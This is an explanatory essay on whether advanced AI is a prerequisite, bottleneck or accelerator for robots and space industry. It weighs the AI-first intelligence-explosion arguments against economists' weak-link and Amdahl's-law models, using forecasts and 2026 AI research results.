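# Is advanced AI a prerequisite for other transformative technologies?

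## What it means for one technology to need another

Forecasters, economists and AI developers disagree about the order in which large new technologies will arrive. Some hold that advanced AI has to come first because other transformative technologies depend on it. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, including research. Transformative technologies are those that would change economic life on the scale of steam power or electricity. Two common examples are humanoid robots and large-scale space activity, meaning industry, settlement or computing beyond Earth on a far larger scale than today's satellites and crewed missions. Governments, companies and researchers rely on some view of this order when they decide what to fund and work on.

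Much of the disagreement comes from the word "need". Someone who says that robots need AI may mean that nobody could ever build useful robots without it, that progress on robots currently depends on progress in AI, or only that AI would help people build them sooner.

### Prerequisite, bottleneck and accelerator

A prerequisite is something that every possible route to a technology requires. A bottleneck is the input that currently limits the rate of progress, so increasing it helps much more than increasing anything else. An accelerator speeds up a technology that would have arrived anyway.

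Baking bread at home shows how a prerequisite, a bottleneck and an accelerator differ. Flour is a prerequisite, but if the cook already has a full sack, it is neither the bottleneck nor an accelerator, because a second sack would not make the loaf ready any sooner. If the cook has run out of yeast and must wait for the shop to open, yeast is the bottleneck. It is not a prerequisite, because baking soda and sour milk will also raise a loaf. Nor is it an accelerator if this cook knows only one recipe and would otherwise go without bread, because the yeast then affects whether there is a loaf, not how soon. A mixing machine that kneads in eight minutes what takes twenty by hand is only an accelerator. It is not a prerequisite, because the cook could make the loaf without it, and it is not the bottleneck, because the dough spends hours rising either way.

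The labels can overlap. If a cook without yeast would have given up on the shop and used baking soda by evening, getting yeast means having bread a few hours earlier, so yeast is both a bottleneck and an accelerator. The claims still require different evidence. People can test whether an input is a bottleneck now by adding more of it and watching what happens. Calling it an accelerator involves a guess about what people would have done without it. Calling it a prerequisite is a claim about every possible route, including those nobody has tried.

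That last claim is very hard to establish, as economic historians found when they studied how countries industrialised. Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries industrialising later than England found substitutes for the capital, skilled labour and entrepreneurs that many had thought a country must build up first. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, summarises the cases: large banks gathered the capital in Germany, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state did much of the work itself. Austin (2016) says the lesson for policy was that latecomers need not wait until they had all the supposed prerequisites. Substitution is not guaranteed, and Fishlow notes that Gerschenkron's theory gave little room to the many countries where development failed. Still, anyone who calls AI a prerequisite for something has to rule out larger teams of human engineers, simpler machines, and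 designs that avoid the problem altogether.

Bottlenecks are easier to find, and they can change as supplies change. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, but once it buys enough planes, the shortage of pilots starts to limit it. Planes and pilots are complements, which means each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way and ask what runs short once it is abundant.

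Complements also make it hard to divide credit by measuring how much would be lost without each input. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR gives a farming example in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Removing all the tractors and other machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, and removing all the people would cut them by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because each input is useless, or nearly so, without the other. So evidence that a future industry would collapse without AI would not show that AI matters more to it than motors or copper.

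### The critical path

Project managers have an exact version of the bottleneck, called the critical path. The US Government Accountability Office's *Ten Best Practices* defines it as the path of longest duration through a project's activities. Its length determines the earliest date the project can finish. Activities off this path have some float, which is the time they can slip before they delay the project's finish.

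Imagine a new aircraft with three parts, which separate teams develop at the same time. The engine takes 4 years, the airframe 7 and the control system 9. The aircraft flies when the slowest part is ready:

time to first flight = max(4, 7, 9) = 9 years

The engine has five years of float, the airframe two and the control system none. Only faster work on control brings the date forward.

| Change to the plan | Engine | Airframe | Control | First flight | Part that sets the date |
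|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 9 | year 9 | control |
| Engine in half the time | 2 | 7 | 9 | year 9 | control |
| Control one year faster | 4 | 7 | 8 | year 8 | control |
| Control two years faster | 4 | 7 | 7 | year 7 | control and airframe |
| Control in a third of the time | 4 | 7 | 3 | year 7 | airframe |

In the last row, the control team saves six years, but the project finishes only two years earlier. Control work goes three times as fast, while the whole project goes about 1.3 times as fast, an instance of a general rule for partial speed-ups. GAO's *Best Practice 6* warns managers that activities on near-critical paths are likely to overtake the existing critical path and drive the schedule. Control was the bottleneck at the start, but once the control team had saved two years, further improvements in control would not have made the aircraft arrive any sooner.

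The result depends on the three teams working in parallel. If the control engineers instead need a finished airframe to test on before they can begin, the project takes 7 + 9 = 16 years, and again cutting control from 9 years to 3 shortens the project by the full six years. So people who agree about how hard each part is can still disagree about how much time AI would save, because they assume different orders of work.

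The result also depends on a complete list of tasks. GAO tells planners that they cannot find the critical path unless they include every task. An aircraft company knows roughly which tasks it faces, but nobody has such a list for a city on Mars. If planners missed a task that takes ten years, that task would be the critical path from the first day.

### Which AI

The claim that AI is the bottleneck is incomplete unless it specifies a level of AI. Amodei also calls for this precision in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and he uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. When asking which technologies depend on which others, it helps to distinguish between present models, AI that matches the best human researchers, and AI that also runs robots and factories.

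Current AI models do a growing but uneven share of research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for its own AI agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

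AI that matches the best human researchers does not yet exist, though some forecasters expect it very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather lose all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human team and no AI. They think such a system will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both systems would do research on AI itself, and a system could be superb at that and still know little about bearings or rocket engines. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would certainly count as advanced AI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

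Cotra described the most demanding level, "self-sufficient AI", in a January 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence. It is a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, mines and robots, that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. Ability alone would not be enough. If AI could run power stations but people had kept that job for themselves, the AI might not be able to keep the grid going after they died. Views on timing differ far more at this level. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* compares Cotra's forecast with that of Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty.

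Cotra offers a scale for cases between these levels, based on what would happen if all the people in a sector stopped working and the AI systems carried on alone. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could still produce anything at all, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the AI play worse. She applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which means making chips, factories and power plants. She judges that current agents are close to adequacy in research but probably short of it, and that production will get there later.

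A claim about what AI can do may be true for one level of AI and false for another. For example, present models could not keep a chip factory running without its engineers, but self-sufficient AI could, by definition. Whether AI that matches the best researchers could do it is an open question on which Cotra and Lee disagree. Lee points out that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. He suspects that the rest of humanity, left with the machines and the textbooks, might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those tasks because doing so is profitable, and that AI may by then be good at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

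Self-sufficient AI includes working robots, so saying that useful robots require it is nearly circular. The claim that robots need advanced AI is informative only for the two lower levels of AI.

### The argument for AI first, step by step

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The technology lacks something, and this lack is what holds it back.
2. AI of a stated level would supply what is missing.
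3. Nothing else would supply it as soon.
4. Supplying it is enough for the technology to go ahead.
5. Therefore people who want the technology should work on AI first.

The argument does not require AI to be a prerequisite. Showing that human engineers would eventually develop the technologies without advanced AI would refute a claim of prerequisite but none of the four premises, because premise 3 is about which route is faster.

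Engineers can supply much of the evidence on what a technology lacks by studying how existing machines fail and what happens when someone provides the supposedly missing input another way. For example, if a robot still drops a cup when a skilled person is controlling it remotely, the problem isn't a lack of intelligence.

If the AI already exists, trials can test whether it would fill the gap. If it does not, the evidence is extrapolation from present models, which is weaker, and the level of capability assumed matters a great deal. It is easier to believe that more capable AI would supply what is missing, but more capable AI also arrives later, which gives every rival route more time to succeed first. An advocate is therefore inconsistent if they use present models to argue that AI will arrive early but self-sufficient AI to argue that it will have the necessary abilities.

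Evidence on rivals to AI has to compare a forecast for AI with a forecast for the best alternative. Gerschenkron's latecomers suggest that the best alternative may be one nobody has listed yet.

The toy aircraft casts doubt on premise 4, since a finished control system does not help until there is an airframe to put it in. The relevant evidence concerns costs, factories, permits and customers, as well as past inventions, where historians can test whether a technology spread once its missing part arrived. Lee gives a small recent example. Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements, worked well when he first saw them at a university in Virginia, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. He could not name a hardware breakthrough that they had lacked, and attributed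 the delay to repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. One company proves little, but this case illustrates how premise 4 could fail.

The conclusion is about where effort should go, and the four premises do not establish it by themselves. It also depends on how much sooner AI would come if more people worked on it, and on how much harm rushing would do. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers within about a year, but they want developers to pause or slow down because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

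People who reject the argument do so at different steps, and the debate has settled into three broad positions. The first is that AI ability will rise rapidly before other technologies take off, setting off a burst of new technology and then of industrial growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) develops this AI-first position at length. The second is that materials, experiments, factories and money determine how fast technology advances, whatever AI can do. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan) discusses a version of this position in which the need for real-world testing slows AI as well. The third is that no technology comes first, because better chips, robots, energy and AI each make the next step in the others cheaper.

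## The case that AI comes first

Proponents of the AI-first position argue that people create new technologies by thinking, so a machine that thinks better than people would speed up the development of all other technologies. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument sixty years ago.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wrote that human survival depends on building one early, and that ultraintelligent machines would then design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention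 that man need ever make". People who quote him often leave out his condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's conclusion follows from his definition only for design. Building a technology also requires casting metal, running tests and paying for a factory, which his argument does not cover.

Demis Hassabis turned the same idea into a business plan for DeepMind, which he co-founded and which is now Google's main AI laboratory. At a Stanford event presented by McDowell (2026), he recalled telling investors in 2010 that the plan was first to solve intelligence, then to use it to solve everything else. By "everything else" he mainly meant the big open questions in science and medicine. There were too many to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help with them all.

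Hassabis chooses problems within science in a similar way. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he pictures knowledge as a tree with "root node" problems, which open new branches of research once solved. His main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many to search one by one. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the right shape within seconds, and the company published predictions for 200 million proteins. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that about three million researchers now use AlphaFold.

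AlphaFold also needed earlier laboratory work. It learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over decades with expensive equipment, and Hassabis says this was "just about enough data". With far fewer structures, DeepMind might have had to wait for laboratories to determine more.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a narrower kind of AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He called it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, and it wouldn't have to be good at unrelated tasks. In related posts, Karnofsky explained why he expected PASTA to cause explosive economic growth. For most of history, more people had more ideas,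 and the ideas produced more resources, which supported more people. This loop ended when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend extra wealth on chips and run more copies of its AI researchers.

Taken literally, PASTA includes the manual work that people do in laboratories. It therefore fills part of the gap in Good's argument, but only by assuming AI that can do more than match the best researchers at desk work.

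### A century of progress in ten years

In a paper that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. The amount of computing hardware available for running AI models multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and better software reduces the computing needed to run a model of a given ability about tenfold a year. These trends would let companies run about 2.5 × 10 = 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

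The two authors say that AI effort is growing about 600 times faster than human effort. This is the ratio of the two growth rates, 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) for AI and 4% for humans. The table applies both rates to the years around parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers. Human effort at parity is set to 1.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total over the year before |
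|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before parity | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.93 | 4% |
| One year before parity | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 8% |
| Parity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| One year after parity | 1.04 | 25.00 | 26.04 | 1,200% |

A year before parity, AI does only about 4% of the research, and total effort is growing by 8%. An advocate can therefore fairly reply that slow progress so far is no evidence against the argument. But this also means that the prediction of rapid growth rests on extrapolation until shortly before that growth begins.

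Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones and people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century's worth of progress in ten years would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly doubling it every year.

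A rough calculation shows why the figure is so much larger than ten. Suppose researchers have needed 4% more effort each year just to keep progress steady. After a century's worth of progress, each further year's worth takes 1.04^100, or about 50, times as much effort as it did at the start. Going ten times faster takes ten times as much again:

10 × 1.04^100 ≈ 505

By the same reasoning, two centuries of progress in a decade would take about 51,000 times the starting effort, and three centuries would take about 3.9 million times.

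The two authors think AI could supply far more than a 600-fold increase. In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity just as training runs reach the limits of electrical power. After that, better algorithms multiply AI effort by 2.5 each year and more hardware doubles it, so it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. They estimate that this would produce more than three centuries' worth of progress. In their aggressive scenario, growth stays at 25-fold a year and AI effort rises about a hundred trillion times.

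In the aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software fast enough to keep the improvement going. Good assumed this would happen, but it may not. If the first AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain, progress fades after a burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that the loop would accelerate, and their conservative scenario does not require it to.

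The conclusion holds even if these forecasts are far off. If AI effort grew only 10,000-fold in the decade, a thousandth of the conservative figure, the rough calculation would still give about 160 years of progress. For an opponent who accepts that AI will reach parity, the exact growth rate therefore matters much less than whether additional thinking would turn into technology at all.

### Experiments and equipment

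MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also takes experiments, manual work and equipment, and that some experiments, such as drug trials, cannot be rushed. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Overall progress is an average, they argue, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on theory or simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine. Researchers could also reuse old data, simulate some experiments and plan the rest very carefully, and people would have strong incentives to build more laboratories. To be cautious, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to cover these physical limits.

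Faster progress on average does not guarantee faster progress in a particular technology. Even if a decade brought a century's worth of progress on average, rocket engines could still improve at their usual rate.

Better planning is more relevant to robots and rockets. A laboratory might have 100 candidate alloys for a gear, only one of which will work, and be able to test one a week. Testing them all could take 100 weeks. If AI narrows the list to five, the search takes at most five weeks, without any new equipment. If AI picks the right alloy first time, the search takes one week, and more thinking can't shorten it. If the test is a two-year wear trial, the laboratory has to wait two years however good its AI is.

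So thinking can substitute for experiments up to a point, beyond which the two are complements. The tenfold allowance assumes that this point is far away. If it is close, no allowance would be large enough, because more thinking would no longer make up for the missing experiments. Even Amodei, who is optimistic about powerful AI, counts slow experiments among the limits on what intelligence can do.

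### From research to factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the burst of new technology to set off an "industrial explosion". Until now, factories have needed workers as well as machines. If AI and dextrous robots could do almost all skilled work, they could mine materials, make parts, and build more robots, power plants and factories. Industry could then grow without waiting for more human workers. They think output could double every few years or even every few months, and they take the speed at which living things reproduce as a sign that still faster growth is possible.

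They also see plenty of room for this growth. Humanity's energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People could produce a hundred times as much by capturing the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that.

All of this depends on capable robots. The authors compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and they name control and cost as the main barriers. They expect AI progress to solve the control problem through better algorithms and larger models. They expect costs to fall as factories make more robots, as happened with solar panels. Since 1976, the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings. The price fell by roughly 27%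 with each doubling.

The solar figures also show how much production a large price cut can take. Someone has to buy expensive early robots before factories can make cheap ones. AI might design a cheaper robot from the start, but the solar comparison is about price cuts that come from making and selling enormous numbers. The authors accept that progress would be fairly gradual at first, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

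### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The best evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where thinking is nearly the only input.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. He thought the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

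In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, casually announced on social media a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5 (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if a map passes a certain test showing that it can be undone near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere (Terence Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample by computer and noted that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

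According to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI then released 372 results on 6 October. By the next day, hardly any humans had understood any of the proofs.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had since the late 1970s treated as a warm-up for the P ≠ NP problem. The result compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

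Three days earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described Claude's failed attempt to prove it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That work took months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

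Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He didn't publish an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers still needed only about a day to confirm the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

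These results make it hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will transform robotics. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, but people who think experiments and factories determine the pace of progress would have predicted the same. The results therefore do little to decide between the two views.

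A great theoretical result can also have almost no practical use. In the same post, Aaronson describes a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. The method solved a problem that had been open for decades, and the researchers who published it wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. The best earlier method took a number of steps proportional to the size of the network times a second factor, which the new method removes. But that factor is no more than about four for any network anyone could ever build, so the new method would hardly help a telephone company.

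### A case that needed a laboratory

Protein design is a harder test for the AI-first view, because nobody can be sure that a new protein works until someone makes it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins to attach to chosen targets, which specialised biology models usually do. For each of five targets, some of the designs appeared to work, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

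The models' success supports the AI-first view because OpenAI did not build them only for biology, which suggests that general reasoning can carry over to a physical science. But roughly eight out of nine designs failed, and finding out which ones required laboratory tests.

Biologists can tolerate that failure rate because they can test many small samples at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of success, testing 26 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. Building and firing 26 full-size rocket engines to find one that worked would cost much more. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, whereas a proof is complete once it has been checked.

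### What would have to be true of robots and rockets

AI's success in mathematics would carry over to robots and rockets only if the main obstacles there were problems that reasoning could solve. These could include hardware problems. If a robot's hand is too clumsy, AI might design a better one, but a better design does not supply missing factories or customers.

AI would also need to tell good attempts from bad ones quickly and reliably. The proof checker Lean makes this possible in mathematics, but no program can certify that a new bearing will last ten years. A simulator can let a robot practise picking up a cup millions of times, but this helps only if the simulated cup slips as a real one would. Rockets need physical tests even when the theory is excellent. In September, Scientific American reported OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes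 predict infinite speeds, which are impossible in nature. Rocket engineers use these equations, but they still have to fire an engine to find out whether it burns steadily.

The necessary data would have to exist already or be quick to collect. In a discussion with Manyika about which problems suit current AI methods, Hassabis looks for a huge range of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear goal to optimise. Robots have a huge range of possible movements, but a goal like "tidy the kitchen" is hard to turn into a score. Rockets have a clearer goal, such as the lowest cost per kilogram delivered to orbit. For both, it is unclear whether simulators and existing records contain enough of what engineers need to know.

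Finally, designing a technology would have to be most of the work. Once someone has a proof, others can copy it for almost nothing, but each robot needs its own motors, materials and assembly, and each launch needs fuel and a launch site. AI could improve all of these, but someone would still have to supply them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large-scale space activity to grow out of an industry that robots have already expanded, so the AI-first argument depends more on robots than on rockets. If AI cannot make robots cheap and capable, their main route to space fails too. Other routes could remain open, since SpaceX, which they credit with driving down launch costs, did so without advanced AI.

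## The case that other inputs set the pace

People who doubt that advanced AI is a prerequisite for other transformative technologies often accept that it will soon think as well as any researcher. They argue that a new technology also takes materials, experiments, factories and money, and that the need for these will limit progress once thinking is no longer scarce.

Economists who make this argument use the term "weak link" for an essential task that limits total output however well people do the other tasks. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because record cold had made the rubber rings in its booster joints brittle. Better engines or faster computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired the economist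 Michael Kremer's 1993 model of economic development, in which one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others.

### Amdahl's law

The argument is easiest to follow for the time a single project takes. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the project now takes (1 − p) + p/s years. Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

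speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that extra processors would do little to speed up a program if part of it had to run one step at a time.

Suppose a company takes a year to develop a robot, with 60% of that time spent on design and analysis and 40% on building and testing prototypes. If AI does the design work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 years, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the design work instantly, the prototypes would still take 0.4 years, so the project could run at most 2.5 times as fast.

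| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, using an AI that is a hundred times as fast instead of ten times makes the whole project only about 13% faster. The project's speed more than doubles if the slower AI does 90% of the work instead of 60%. Forecasting how much of the work AI can do therefore matters more than forecasting how clever it will become.

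Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks are done one after another. If the company can test one prototype while designing the next, it has to look for the critical path instead, as in the toy aircraft example. The law also takes the 40% as given, an assumption that many replies to the weak-link argument dispute.

### From one project to a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the US economy. They treat total output, Y, as the result of many tasks:

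Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is how much of the first task the economy performs, and a₁ is that task's weight. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, an unlimited amount of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below one, so every task is essential and output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited.

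At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1. With two groups of tasks, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂)

If each group's present output counts as 1, the weights are the groups' shares of total spending. Suppose AI multiplies the output of the second group by s, and that group's share is p. Then:

Y = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The argument is Amdahl's law with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). Jones (2026) gave the same figure to a Stanford audience in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

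For other values of the elasticity of substitution σ, an unlimited supply of tasks that make up a share p of GDP multiplies output by (1/(1−p))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to software and to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at roughly a third of GDP.

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
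| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The software result is small in every row, but the gain from cognitive work ranges from modest to enormous. Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also explain why the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. As further evidence, they note that the share of business income going to owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

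The calculation leaves out two things that would make the gain larger. It keeps everyone in their present jobs, so accountants and programmers whose work AI has taken over do not move to other work. It also counts only the tasks that software performs today. Software that designed motors or ran a laboratory would be doing tasks that are now part of the other 98%.

### What automation has done since 1950

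Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Over that time Americans adopted electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers, and none of these lifted the long-run growth rate. Jones observes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He also allows that growth might have slowed without each of these inventions, in which case AI might keep it at 2% for a while longer.

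Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to productivity growth, meaning growth in output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain. In US private business, productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. They also estimated that at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over a task that people still did in 1950. The loss was smaller in individual industries, ranging from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles, partly because the data for most of them start in 1987.

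This suggests that the big gains came from using machines for new tasks, and that improving them at old tasks soon brought little further benefit. A combine harvester ten times as fast would not help much if people still had to load every truck by hand.

The estimates depend on ChatGPT's judgments. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the method's lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical result therefore needs to be checked by people who know the industries.

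### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then used their model to run two simulations of the future. In the model, machines can take over research tasks as well as production tasks. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of the extra output pays for more research. The simulations differ in how fast machines improve. In one, machines keep improving at the pace seen across US business as a whole, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

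| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | about 2.6% by 2075 | about 7% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 4% higher in 2040 and 15% higher in 2060 | about 3 times as high in 2040 |

These figures come from Jones's May 2026 slides, which show somewhat faster growth than the earlier March draft. In the March version of the computer-industry simulation, incomes became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. A real economy would hit some limit first, but the result shows that the weak-link model does not rule out explosive growth, and Jones says that growth could explode, "but slowly".

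Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from growth figures which future they were in.

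Jones uses radiology to show how the model works in a single occupation. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and when a machine helps with it, the others become more valuable.

### Could AI do the remaining tasks too?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagree about AI and growth mainly because they expect different economic outcomes from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two critics have explained where they think the weak-link model goes wrong.

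Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's assumption that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. In the robot project, once AI has made design ten times as fast, the year's work has shrunk to 0.40 years of prototypes and 0.06 years of design. Halving the design time again would save 0.03 years. Halving the prototype time would save 0.20 years and raise the total speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8. The company therefore has a strong incentive to speed up prototypes next, and it can use its AI to do so.

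Coey also suggests adding a third kind of worker to the model. In the current model, people or machines do each task, and the number of people grows slowly. Companies could build "digital workers" as fast as they could pay for them, which would ease the labour shortage that slows growth in the model. AI might also change research itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti's simulations cannot include such a change because they base their figures for research on past data.

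Coey concedes that suggesting additions is far easier than building a model that includes them. Some economists have built related models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

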